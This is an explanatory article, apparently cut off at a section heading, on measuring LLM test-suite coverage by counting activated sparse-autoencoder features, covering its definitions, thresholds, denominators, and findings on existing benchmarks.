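# Counting activated sparse-autoencoder features as test coverage for language models

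## What are sparse-autoencoder features, and why count them in a test suite?

Feature coverage measures how thoroughly a set of prompts tests a large language model. It adapts an idea from software engineering, where developers count the lines of a program that their tests execute. Feature coverage counts features, which are recurring patterns in the model's internal activity that a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), has learned to separate from one another. A test suite covers a feature if at least one prompt in the suite activates it. Since late 2025, several research groups have counted features this way, and some have written new prompts for features that no existing prompt activates.

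A test suite here means any set of prompts that someone runs on a model to find failures, such as a public benchmark of exam questions or a red-teaming set, which contains prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Passing shows that the model can handle those prompts, but not how it would handle prompts that nobody thought to include. An overall score also hides differences in performance within the suite. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, where Didolkar and colleagues had found scores on individual topics from 27% to 74% behind an overall score of 54%. That breakdown relies on topic labels, which are usually coarse and only sort existing prompts, so a subject with no prompts does not appear in the results.

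### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Programmers have had a partial answer to the same problem since the 1960s. A code-coverage tool records which lines of a program run during the tests and reports them as a share of all lines. If a banking program has a branch for overdrawn accounts and no test includes an overdrawn account, the tool lists the lines of that branch as never executed, and the programmer knows what test to write next. Google has computed coverage for one billion lines of code a day, according to *Code coverage at Google*. High coverage doesn't show that code is well tested. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), writing on Google's testing blog, point out that a test may execute a line without checking the result, and that an edge case can go untested inside code with full coverage. A low percentage is more informative, because it shows that large parts of the product are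 untested. They conclude that the uncovered lines matter more than the covered ones, and that a person should judge which gaps are acceptable, since some lines, such as debug messages, hardly need a test. The usual metrics treat every line alike, as Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues (2024) observe in a later study of Google's practice.

Line counting tells a tester almost nothing about a neural network. The program that runs the network is largely a routine of multiplications and additions, much the same for every input, and whatever the network has learned sits in the numbers that the routine multiplies. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the networks they tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. A neuron is one computing unit, which combines the numbers it receives and passes a single number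 on. Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. They call a neuron activated when its output exceeds a threshold $t$, for instance 0, and they divide the number of activated neurons by the number of all neurons. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, neuron coverage is

$$\mathrm{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \ \text{for at least one}\ x \in T\,\}|}{|N|}$$

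The formula printed in the paper has "for all" inputs instead of "at least one", but the paper's definition in words requires only one input, as does the restatement in *RobOT* (2021), a later work on testing neural networks. The paper's worked example is a toy network of eight neurons that sorts pictures into cars and faces. A photograph of a red car pushes five of the eight neurons above zero, so its coverage is 0.625.

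In the same toy network, one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, and few random pictures activate both. If the network mistakes a clown for a car, ordinary testing is therefore unlikely to reveal it. Pei and colleagues hoped to catch errors like this. But the formula counts neurons one at a time, so a picture of a pale face and a picture of a red car would together cover both neurons and leave the clown untested.

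DeepXplore also generated tests. It altered an input step by step to activate a neuron that no earlier test had activated and, at the same time, to make several networks trained for the same task disagree about the answer. It treated disagreement as a sign of an error, so people did not have to label each new input. Pei and colleagues note that high neuron coverage alone may not expose many errors. A tester who counts anything inside a model still needs another way to tell good answers from bad ones.

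The main objection to neuron coverage is that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In the toy network each neuron corresponds to a single property, but Pei and colleagues concede in a footnote that real neurons do not always do so, and language models are very different from the toy network in this respect. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A single Korean sentence is enough to mark it as covered, even if the test suite contains no HTTP requests. *RACC* (2026), which proposes other coverage criteria, raises the practical objection that neuron-level criteria were developed for small networks and require too much computation at the scale of language models.

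Superposition is a likely cause of polysemantic neurons. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which works because only a few concepts are present at once. Concepts would then be directions in the space of activations, and a single neuron's activation would not reliably indicate any one concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) adds that there is little reason to expect concepts to line up with individual units in some parts of a model, such as the residual stream (the running state to which each layer adds its output).

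### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called the activation vector $x$. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, this list has 4,096 entries. If the superposition hypothesis is right, $x$ is roughly a sum of a few directions from a set of far more than 4,096. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to learn that set.

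It has two parts. The encoder computes one number for each feature, its activation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the activation of feature $i$ as

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ is a list of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The outcome is a much longer list than $x$, nearly all of it zeros, which makes it a sparse code. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the few entries that are not zero:

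$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each feature $i$ consists of a rule for when it is active and a direction $d_i$ that it contributes when active.

Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss as small as possible over millions or billions of activation vectors. In the basic version, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, lay out step by step, the loss is

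$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation and so favours rebuilding $x$ from few features. Without it, the autoencoder could reproduce its input without separating it into distinct features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If it is too high, the code loses information, and if it is too low, many features are active at once and become hard to interpret. Templeton and colleagues multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of $d_i$. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without making the code any sparser.

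Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replace the penalty with a top-$k$ rule. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is just the reconstruction error. This sets the number of active features directly, whereas $\lambda$ has to be tuned by trial and error. It also stops the penalty from shrinking activations that should be large.

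An autoencoder's dictionary is the full set of features it learns at one place in one model. Dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely. Within a year, Gao and colleagues had trained a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4, and Anthropic had dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, where on average fewer than 300 features were active at any token. Companies don't release the activations of such models, so outside testers depend on open models with published dictionaries. *Qwen-Scope*, a large collection released by the Qwen Team at Alibaba in May 2026, covers seven models whose activation vectors have 2,048 to 5,120 entries. Every layer has its own dictionary of 32K to 128K features, and a top-$k$ rule keeps 50 or 100 of them active at each token. Qwen3-8B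 has about 65,000 features at each of 36 layers, or about 2.4 million in total. With $k$ at 50, about one feature in 1,300 is active at a given token and layer.

### Feature descriptions and dead features

Training produces features that are numbered but unlabeled. Researchers interpreted feature 31,164,353 in the largest Claude dictionary by looking at the text that activated it. Its strongest activations were almost all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and its weaker ones were on similar bridges and other monuments. The feature was also active on sentences about the bridge in several other languages.

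Nobody can read the evidence for millions of features, so a language model usually writes the feature description, a short account of what the feature responds to. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open pipeline for this, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran 10 million tokens of general text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then prompted another model, Llama 3.1 70B, with 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, marking the activating tokens and their activation strengths. In one case, the excerpts included phrases about retreating, returning and circling back, and the model described the feature as responding to prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with a sense of return or reversal. They put the cost at $200 for a million features.

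If the describing model sees only the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly, it tends to write a specific description that doesn't fit weaker activations. Excerpts from the whole range of strengths can lead to a description too broad to be useful. Paulo and colleagues therefore test each description by giving it to a scoring model, which has to pick out the passages that activate the feature from a mixed set. Some features do badly on these tests because their pattern is in the text the model produces. For example, the text that activates one feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B has no simple description, but when the researchers switched the feature on, the model produced words related to reputation.

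Other features never activate. During training, a feature's output can become zero on every input, after which the ordinary loss no longer corrects it. Such features are called dead. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues used the same criterion. By that standard, about 2% of the 1-million-feature Claude dictionary was dead, 35% of the 4-million one and 65% of the 34-million one, which left the largest with only about 12 million working features. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead when they took no precautions. They reduced this to 7% in their GPT-4 dictionary, partly by adding a loss term that trains dead features on the error left by the active ones. The Qwen Team used the same kind of term and reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all its dictionaries.

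For a tester, a dead feature is like unreachable code. It looks like a gap in coverage, but no realistic prompt is likely to activate it. Dead features are hard to tell from rare ones because whether a feature activates depends on the sample of text. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% were never active over 10 million tokens split into 256-token passages. With 1,024-token passages, the length used to train the autoencoder, 5% were never active. On a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% were never active, even with 256-token passages.

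### The proposal and the two claims behind it

In its simplest form the proposal is neuron coverage with a different list in the denominator. The tester chooses a set $F$ of target features, which may be a whole dictionary or a part of it, such as the features whose descriptions bear on safety. A feature counts as covered if its activation rises above a threshold, often zero, somewhere in at least one prompt. *Qwen-Scope* defines the coverage of a set of prompts $T$ accordingly:

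$$\mathrm{Cov}(T) = \frac{|\{\,f \in F : f \ \text{is active on at least one}\ x \in T\,\}|}{|F|}$$

If 2,000 features qualify as targets and the suite activates 1,700 of them, coverage is 85% and 300 features are uncovered. As with code coverage, the list of what is uncovered is more useful than the percentage, because each uncovered feature comes with a description that a person or a language model can use to write a prompt. Running the model on that prompt then shows whether it activates the feature. *Less is Enough* (2026) applies the same reasoning to training data by computing a set of missing features and generating examples to supply them.

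Counting features instead of neurons makes sense only if features are better units. The argument is that a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, so covering a feature gives the tester more definite information about what the prompts contained. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons from the same model. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each, then used it to predict where the feature or neuron would be active on new text. The features were significantly more interpretable on average by this test. The researchers also found that 82% of the features they checked had no close match among the neurons, with even the best-matching neuron having a correlation of 0.3 or less.

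Counting features as coverage also assumes that an unactivated feature marks an untested behaviour. The equivalent step is trivial for code, since nobody can have observed the effects of a line that never ran. For features, it requires an assumption about what they represent. *Qwen-Scope* treats each one as a "micro-capability", something that the model can do and that a benchmark either exercises or does not. Experiments that force features on give this view some support. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge, so the feature affected the model's output as well as responding to its input. But the same researchers caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different, and a feature that is active on text about deception could reflect any of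 the three. Bohacek and colleagues also note that their method can detect gaps only in concepts that the autoencoder has learned to represent.

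## How is feature coverage calculated?

A coverage figure depends on what counts as a prompt activating a feature, how the results for single prompts combine into a result for the suite, and which features go into the denominator. Published measures differ on all three, so their percentages are not comparable. They all start from the activation $a_f(x,t)$ of each feature $f$ on each token $t$ of a prompt $x$.

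### When a prompt activates a feature

An autoencoder gives each feature a separate activation for every token. To decide whether the prompt activates a feature, the tester first has to reduce that feature's activations to one number, a step called pooling. Suppose a feature for robbery has an activation of 3.0 on the word "rob" in a ten-token question and zero on the other nine tokens. Its maximum over the prompt is 3.0, its average is 0.3, and its value at the last token is 0.

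Taking the maximum activation across tokens can detect a feature that is active for only one word. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a toolkit for analysing collections of text, uses the maximum and then converts each result to a yes or no. However, an incidental word can be enough to activate a feature, so a recipe for bath bombs might activate one for explosives. Averaging is less sensitive to stray words but weakens brief signals. The last token is the only one whose activations can reflect the whole prompt, because the activations at each token reflect only the text up to that point. It is also where the model begins its answer.

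Comparisons of the three pooling methods have not shown that one is clearly best. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looks for environmental, social and governance themes in text, got its best results with the last token on the environmental task and with the maximum on the other two. However, it pooled ordinary activation vectors rather than autoencoder features. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 27B to compare the features active on pairs of sentences. Only last-token pooling cleanly separated related sentences from unrelated ones. Even with that method, on average only 63% of the features active on either an English sentence or its paraphrase were active on both. A prompt's list of active features therefore depends partly on its wording, and a test suite with one wording per subject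 may miss features that another wording would activate.

Pooling also limits how high the count can go. If a top-$k$ rule keeps 50 features per token and only the last token is counted, a suite of 200 prompts can cover at most 10,000 of the roughly 65,000 features at one layer of Qwen3-8B, however varied the prompts are. If pooling takes the maximum over all tokens, a single 100-token prompt could in principle activate 5,000. Maximum pooling favors long prompts because each token is another chance for a feature to activate. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie et al., 2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the length of a text and its number of active features in Alpaca, a set of training instructions. A fair comparison of two suites should therefore match the number of tokens as well as the number of prompts.

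A smaller problem is that chat models receive each prompt inside a fixed template of system text and role markers, so a feature that is active on the template would count as covered whatever the user wrote. *Less is Enough* takes the maximum only over the tokens after the template.

The tester then compares the number for each feature and prompt with a threshold. Zero is the most common choice, but its meaning depends on the autoencoder. With a plain ReLU, any positive value counts, however small. With a top-$k$ rule, a value above zero means that the feature was among the $k$ strongest at some token, so a moderately active feature may not count because others were stronger. The dictionaries in Karne's experiments use a third rule, JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets everything below it to zero. Yang and colleagues trained with a top-$k$ rule but counted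 a feature only if its activation was also above 10. That threshold does not carry over to other dictionaries, since each has its own scale of activations.

Small changes in the threshold can change coverage a lot, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without its threshold. *Less is Enough* measured how many of a fixed list of features the same generated data activated at thresholds of 0, 1 and 2. Coverage fell from 81.8% to 45.8% and then to 40.7% on a toxicity-detection task, and from 91.4% to 61.6% and then to 52.9% on an instruction-following task. On the toxicity task, nearly half of the features covered at a threshold of 0 had activations of 1 or less.

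### Combining the prompts

The usual way to combine prompts is a union. If $F(x)$ is the set of features that prompt $x$ activates, a suite $D$ covers

$$F(D) = \bigcup_{x \in D} F(x)$$

*Qwen-Scope* calls this set the footprint of a benchmark. Adding a prompt never shrinks the footprint, and enlarges it only if the prompt activates a feature not already in the set. Yang and colleagues use this property to choose training data. They go through the examples from the longest instruction to the shortest and keep one only if it activates a feature that no earlier choice did. If a full pass yields too few examples, they clear the list of covered features and start again.

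The alternative is to add up activations, which preserves information about how often and how strongly each feature was active. Concave coverage is a middle course in which each further activation of a feature adds less to the total than the one before. *H-MSAE* (2026), a method for selecting training conversations, uses a version of concave coverage that accounts for the quality of the examples and organises features at several levels of detail.

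Some evidence suggests that a yes-or-no record loses little information. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), simple text classifiers given only the on-or-off state of each feature did better than classifiers trained on the model's raw activations or on word counts. *Less is Enough* compared its yes-or-no count with versions weighted by the share of examples that activate each feature and by the average strength. On toxicity detection, the resulting classifiers scored 62.6, 61.7 and 63.0 respectively on a 100-point measure of precision and recall. The first score had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the experiment does not show that any version is better. Both studies concern classification and training data, where a few examples of a pattern may be enough, but a tester looking for a rare failure may need to know how many prompts probed each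 feature.

### Choosing the denominator

The simplest denominator is the total number of features in the dictionary. Bohacek and colleagues report their main results over all features because filtering would introduce selection bias, and they accept that low-quality and near-duplicate features add noise. The total also includes dead features, which never activate, so coverage cannot reach 100%. The resulting figure means little for a specialised suite, since a mathematics benchmark would not be expected to activate features for football.

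A second option is to count only the features that some reference corpus activates. This excludes dead features, but also any rare feature that the corpus doesn't activate. If the corpus contains nothing about a certain kind of fraud, the lack of tests for that fraud will not appear as a gap.

The third option is to ask a language model which features matter for the purpose of the test. In *Less is Enough*, GPT-4o-mini summarises the ten passages that activate each feature most strongly and rates the feature's relevance to the task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". Only a "No" removes the feature. For each of three tasks, two graduate-level annotators checked a sample of the features that GPT-4o-mini had kept. They agreed that 84% to 86% were relevant and that 4% to 6% were not, and the rest were unclear or disputed. They did not check the rejected features, so the audit gives no estimate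 of how many relevant ones GPT-4o-mini removed. Removing a relevant feature is the worse error for a tester, because that feature no longer appears in the list of gaps.

The researchers also flipped some of the relevance labels at random to see how errors would affect the results. With 20% of labels flipped, coverage fell from 81.8% to 72.9%. Of all the features listed as missing before or after the flips, only two thirds were on both lists. The coverage percentage can therefore look fairly stable while the list of missing features, which a tester would act on, changes considerably.

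Relevance also depends on the benchmark. Bohacek and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether activity on each feature would plausibly help or hurt a model's accuracy on each benchmark. In the Llama dictionary, the share of features judged relevant ranged from 4.9% to 34.5% across benchmarks, a sevenfold difference in the denominator of the coverage calculation.

### Four published definitions

Feature Activation Coverage, the measure in *Less is Enough*, combines a judge with a reference corpus. Let $R_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the relevant features that the reference corpus activates, and $R_D$ the relevant features that the dataset $D$ activates, both by the maximum over tokens. The measure and its list of missing features are

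$$\mathrm{FAC}(D) = \frac{|R_D|}{|R_{\mathrm{ref}}|}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{miss}} = R_{\mathrm{ref}} \setminus R_D$$

Dividing the number of features the dataset activates by the number the reference corpus activates can give a different result from counting only the features they share. Suppose the reference corpus activates features 1, 2 and 3 and the dataset activates 1, 2 and 4. The first method gives 3/3, or 100%, although the dataset doesn't activate feature 3. The second gives 2/3.

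The percentages in the paper seem to use a narrower denominator than the formula. They appear to be the share of the starting data's missing features that the new data covered. For a task where the starting data lacked five features, every reported value is a multiple of one fifth, and where it lacked seven, every value is a multiple of one seventh. For toxicity detection, the starting data lacked 214 features, and the reported 81.8% matches 175 out of 214. A dataset that already covered most relevant features would have higher overall coverage than these numbers suggest.

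*Qwen-Scope* has two measures, and the first is for studying how repetitive a benchmark is. It pools by last token and compares a random subset $S$ of $n$ prompts with the footprint of the full benchmark of $N$ prompts:

$$c_n = \mathbb{E}_{|S|=n}\left[\frac{|F(S)|}{|F(D)|}\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all subsets of that size. No sampling is necessary to compute it. If $m_f$ of the $N$ prompts activate feature $f$, the chance that a random subset misses the feature is a ratio of two binomial coefficients, so

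$$c_n = \frac{1}{|F(D)|}\sum_{f \in F(D)}\left[1 - \binom{N-m_f}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}\right]$$

A random subset of five prompts from a benchmark of ten is certain to have in its footprint a feature that nine of the ten prompts activate, but has a 50% chance of including a feature that only one prompt activates. If a benchmark has many such rarely activated features, its coverage curve rises slowly, and discarding prompts reduces coverage.

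Since the denominator is the benchmark's own footprint, $c_n$ always reaches 1 when $n = N$. It cannot reveal what the whole benchmark lacks. It also conceals differences in breadth, as the Qwen Team illustrates with two benchmarks of equal size whose coverage grows in a straight line, one activating 1,000 features in total and the other 2,000. Their curves are identical. The team therefore multiplies the average height of the curve by the number of prompts per feature, which gives a redundancy score of

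$$\hat{R}(D) = \frac{N}{|F(D)|}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n$$

If both benchmarks have 1,000 prompts, the scores are about 0.5 and 0.25, and the broader one counts as less redundant.

The second *Qwen-Scope* measure is for safety training data. A judge model reads each feature's description and scores the feature from 0 to 1 for how useful it would be in safety training. Features that score above a cut-off become targets, which can come from several layers. Coverage is $\mathrm{Cov}(D)$ from the previous section, with the maximum over all tokens and a threshold of zero. This measure has no reference corpus, so its value cannot exceed 100%, and a target that no natural text activates would stay in the denominator. Because the two measures use different pooling, a prompt may cover a feature under the second measure but not under the first.

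Bohacek and colleagues avoid the yes-or-no decision. Their score for a feature begins with its average activation per token in each prompt, which keeps long prompts from dominating:

$$\bar{s}_f(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_t a_f(x,t)$$

They add this up over a benchmark and divide by the same total for the average feature in the dictionary, which has $K$ features:

$$\chi_f(D) = \frac{\sum_{x\in D}\bar{s}_f(x)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{g=1}^{K}\sum_{x\in D}\bar{s}_g(x)}$$

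A score of 1 means the feature is as active as the average feature on that benchmark, and 0.1 means it is a tenth as active. To assess a collection of benchmarks, the researchers average each feature's scores, giving every benchmark equal weight regardless of its size. They call a feature missing if its average is below a small cut-off, printed as $e^{-5}$. Taken literally, this is about 0.007, but it may be computer notation for 0.00001. Of the remaining features, they call the lowest-scoring tenth underrepresented and the highest-scoring tenth overrepresented.

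Unlike a union, a feature's score can fall when prompts are added. The scores in a dictionary always average 1, so new prompts that strongly activate some features lower the scores of the rest. A feature can therefore become "underrepresented" even if every prompt that activates it stays in the collection. The label is also relative, because some tenth of the features is always at the bottom, however thorough the collection. However, the scores do not depend heavily on individual prompts. When the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the examples, the coverage scores for Llama had a standard deviation of only 0.025.

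| Measure | Result for one prompt | Combination | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Activation Coverage (*Less is Enough*) | Maximum after the chat template, above a threshold (default 0) | Union | Relevant features active in a reference corpus |
| Expected coverage $c_n$ (*Qwen-Scope*) | Above 0 at the last token | Union, averaged over random subsets | The benchmark's own footprint |
| Target coverage $\mathrm{Cov}(D)$ (*Qwen-Scope*) | Maximum over all tokens, above 0 | Union | Features that a judge rates useful for safety training |
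| Continuous score (Bohacek and colleagues) | Average over tokens, no threshold | Sum | Average activity of all features in the dictionary |

### A worked example

For example, a dictionary might have eight features. One is dead, and a judge considers four of the others relevant to safety. A tester runs a suite of prompts and records each feature's highest activation across all tokens in the suite.

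| Feature | Description | Relevant to safety | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests for help with theft | Yes | 4.2 |
| 2 | Insults | Yes | 0.6 |
| 3 | Self-harm | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | Forged documents | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | French text | No | 7.5 |
| 6 | Dates | No | 2.1 |
| 7 | Computer code | No | 3.3 |
| 8 | None (dead) | No | 0 |

At a threshold of zero, the suite activates five features, two of them relevant to safety. If the tester raises the threshold to 1, the feature for insults no longer counts as activated. The reference corpus in this example activates all seven live features above 1.

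| Denominator | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 5/8 = 62.5% | 4/8 = 50% |
| Features active in the reference corpus | 5/7 = 71.4% | 4/7 = 57.1% |
| Features relevant to safety | 2/4 = 50% | 1/4 = 25% |

The same suite's coverage ranges from 25% to 71%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage by 12.5 points over the whole dictionary but by 25 points over the safety features, because each feature is a larger share of the shorter list. The list of gaps also changes. Over the whole dictionary, it includes feature 8, for which nobody can write a prompt. Over the safety features, it contains self-harm and forged documents at the lower threshold, and insults as well at the higher one.

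A higher threshold can hide a gap when the denominator comes from a reference corpus. Suppose the insult feature activated as weakly in the reference corpus as in the suite. At a threshold of 1, it would drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. Coverage would be 4/6, or 66.7%, and the result would not show that insults needed testing. *Less is Enough* reports a similar effect. The number of missing features hardly changed between thresholds of 1 and 2, because the stricter threshold applied to both the reference corpus and the dataset.

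### What a yes-or-no count leaves out

All activations above the threshold count equally, although their strength can indicate whether the prompt is about the subject in the feature's description. At a threshold of zero, a question about another monument could count as covering the Golden Gate Bridge feature by activating it weakly.

The calculation also ignores how many prompts activate each feature, so a feature counts as fully covered after one. The Qwen Team describes its count as "intentionally coarse", a first estimate of which features the data activate, and suggests that people with a larger budget also write examples for features that few prompts activate. If a model gives a harmful answer to 5% of the prompts that activate a feature, a single prompt has a 95% chance of missing the problem, and it would take 59 independent prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

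The count also doesn't record which features were active together. The clown went untested in the neuron-coverage example for the same reason, and better units do not fix this. Bohacek and colleagues found that MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam questions, hardly ever activated a feature for Cuba together with one for invasions or military conflict, and that it had no question on the Cuban Missile Crisis. Counting pairs would expose such gaps, but 2,000 target features form almost two million pairs, and no sensible prompt would activate most of them.

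Finally, the count does not depend on the model's answer. All four measures can be computed from the prompt alone, and they do not even require the model under test. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* runs all text through one fixed "reader" model, whichever model wrote it. Two models that respond in opposite ways to a harmful request could therefore have the same coverage.

Bohacek and colleagues state explicitly that an active feature does not imply competence, and they calculate performance separately. If $m(x)$ is the model's score on prompt $x$, from 0 to 1, its performance on feature $f$ is

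$$\chi^{\mathrm{model}}_f(D) = \frac{\sum_{x\in D} m(x)\,\bar{s}_f(x)}{\sum_{x\in D}\bar{s}_f(x)}$$

This is an average of the model's scores, weighted by how strongly each prompt activates the feature. It is undefined for a feature that no prompt activates. A low average may mean that the model is weak on whatever the feature represents, but the researchers warn that the feature may instead be most active on the hardest questions, and their method does not correct for difficulty.

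## What do existing benchmarks leave untested by this measure?

Two research groups have applied feature counts to widely used benchmarks. Bohacek and colleagues looked for features that a collection of benchmarks barely activates. The Qwen Team looked for repetition among a benchmark's prompts and between benchmarks.

### Features missing from ten benchmarks

Bohacek and colleagues ran ten benchmarks through Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, using a dictionary of about 65,500 features that the company Goodfire had trained at layer 19. The benchmarks test factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias.

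Most features had low coverage scores, and a few very active ones dominated the average. One of the ten highest-scoring features was for English Premier League football, especially the Manchester teams, and another marked the start of a new conversation. The conversation feature is probably active on every prompt. Because scores are relative, a few features like this lower the scores of all the others. The researchers also conclude that many benchmarks overrepresent obedience, authority and instruction-following, although the top features they list are about other things.

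The whole suite missed 314 features, which the paper reports as 1% of the dictionary. The exact share is 0.5% of all features, or 0.7% of the 45,199 that were later sorted by relevance. Every individual benchmark except Vectara missed at least 30% of the features.

The suite's figure is so much lower partly because a feature can count as present if it is active on just one of the ten benchmarks. The suite score is an average, and the cut-off for a missing feature is 0.007 at most, so a feature that is inactive on nine benchmarks still counts as present if its activity on the tenth is 7% of the average feature's. Vectara, a document-summarisation benchmark, probably supplies many of these features, because documents contain more varied text than short questions do. The measure counts a feature as covered even if it is active only on those documents, though it has hardly been tested in any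 other sense.

The features with the least coverage included many about the assistant itself. One of the bottom ten was "The assistant should maintain professional boundaries when asked to roleplay". Those missing altogether included features for the assistant explaining its limitations or capabilities, the assistant explaining why it needs more information, and regulatory compliance. Bohacek and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks neglect polite refusal and discussion of the AI's own workings.

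The choice of benchmarks may account for much of this. None of the ten is designed to test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a suite that included a red-teaming set might not have the same gap. The researchers also counted features only on the prompts, while a feature for an assistant explaining its limitations might be active mainly on the model's reply. They did include replies when they analysed Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which people vote for the better of two models' answers, but a feature for rejecting inappropriate requests was still among those with the lowest coverage. This makes it less likely that leaving out the replies explains the whole gap, although it is only one example from one dataset.

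### Separating relevant gaps from harmless ones

Many of the gaps in a single benchmark are harmless. To find the ones that matter, Bohacek and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 2.5, a definition of each benchmark and a list of features, and asked which features were "absolutely critical" to that benchmark. They then checked examples by hand. They report that AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, lacked a feature for "thorough and objective assessment of evidence", and that SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, lacked one for instructions on how someone should behave. Other examples are less convincing. LogicBench, a test of logical inference, lacked a feature for mathematical and logical concepts "across multiple languages", which matters only if the benchmark is supposed to be multilingual.

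For the suite as a whole, Gemini filtered the list of gaps using a prompt that described critical features as generally concerning safety, performance or metacognition, and gave the ability to reject requests as an example of metacognition. Refusal would naturally appear on such a list. However, the coverage ranking does not depend on Gemini, and the role-play feature was near the bottom of it.

The relevance judgements in the previous section came from a separate step. The table gives the share of described features that Gemini judged relevant to each benchmark, for Llama and for Gemma 2 2B, a smaller Google model.

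| Benchmark | What it tests | Relevant features, Llama | Relevant features, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | Accuracy of summaries | 34.5% | 44.3% |
| AGIEval | Exam questions | 33.0% | 48.0% |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions | 30.7% | 53.1% |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | 20.9% | 22.6% |
| LogicBench | Logical inference | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| BBQ | Social bias in answers | 14.2% | 19.7% |
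| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes in paired sentences | 11.9% | 15.1% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 11.2% | 13.6% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| WinoGrande | Resolving ambiguous references | 4.9% | 8.2% |

The order of the benchmarks is similar for the two dictionaries, but the shares of relevant features differ. Gemini classified 31% of the Llama features and 53% of the Gemma features as relevant to Natural Questions.

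Of the features in the dictionary, 95% are irrelevant to WinoGrande and 67% to AGIEval, so either benchmark could miss 30% of the dictionary and still activate every relevant feature. These percentages are shares of the whole dictionary rather than of the missing features, so they don't show how many relevant features each benchmark lacks. The researchers released the relevance labels, so anyone can recompute coverage over the relevant features alone, but their main results use the full dictionary.

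### Missing features and missing subjects

For the 2026 ICML conference, Bohacek and colleagues expanded the study to cover five models and more than a dozen benchmarks. Some of the added results let readers compare a feature's description with the contents of a benchmark.

In two cases, low coverage reflected material missing from the benchmark. SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks from twelve software projects, had low coverage of features for compilation and computer security, and none of the twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, features for historical events and for the Middle East were almost never active together, which suggested that the benchmark had no questions on the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis. A keyword search and manual review confirmed this.

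Other results are hard to reconcile with what the benchmarks contain. Two of the features with the lowest coverage in MMLU were described as "History articles" and "Medical studies and patients", yet MMLU has whole sections on history and medicine. For a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the features missing from all ten benchmarks included one for "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", although the ten included MATH and GSM8K. Perhaps these features respond to something narrower than their descriptions suggest, such as the style of a journal article. A dictionary may also contain several features for similar mathematics, so one can be inactive while the others are active.

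An uncovered feature is therefore only a possible gap until someone checks it against the prompts. Bohacek and colleagues do not report what share of the gaps such a check would confirm.

### Repetition within a benchmark

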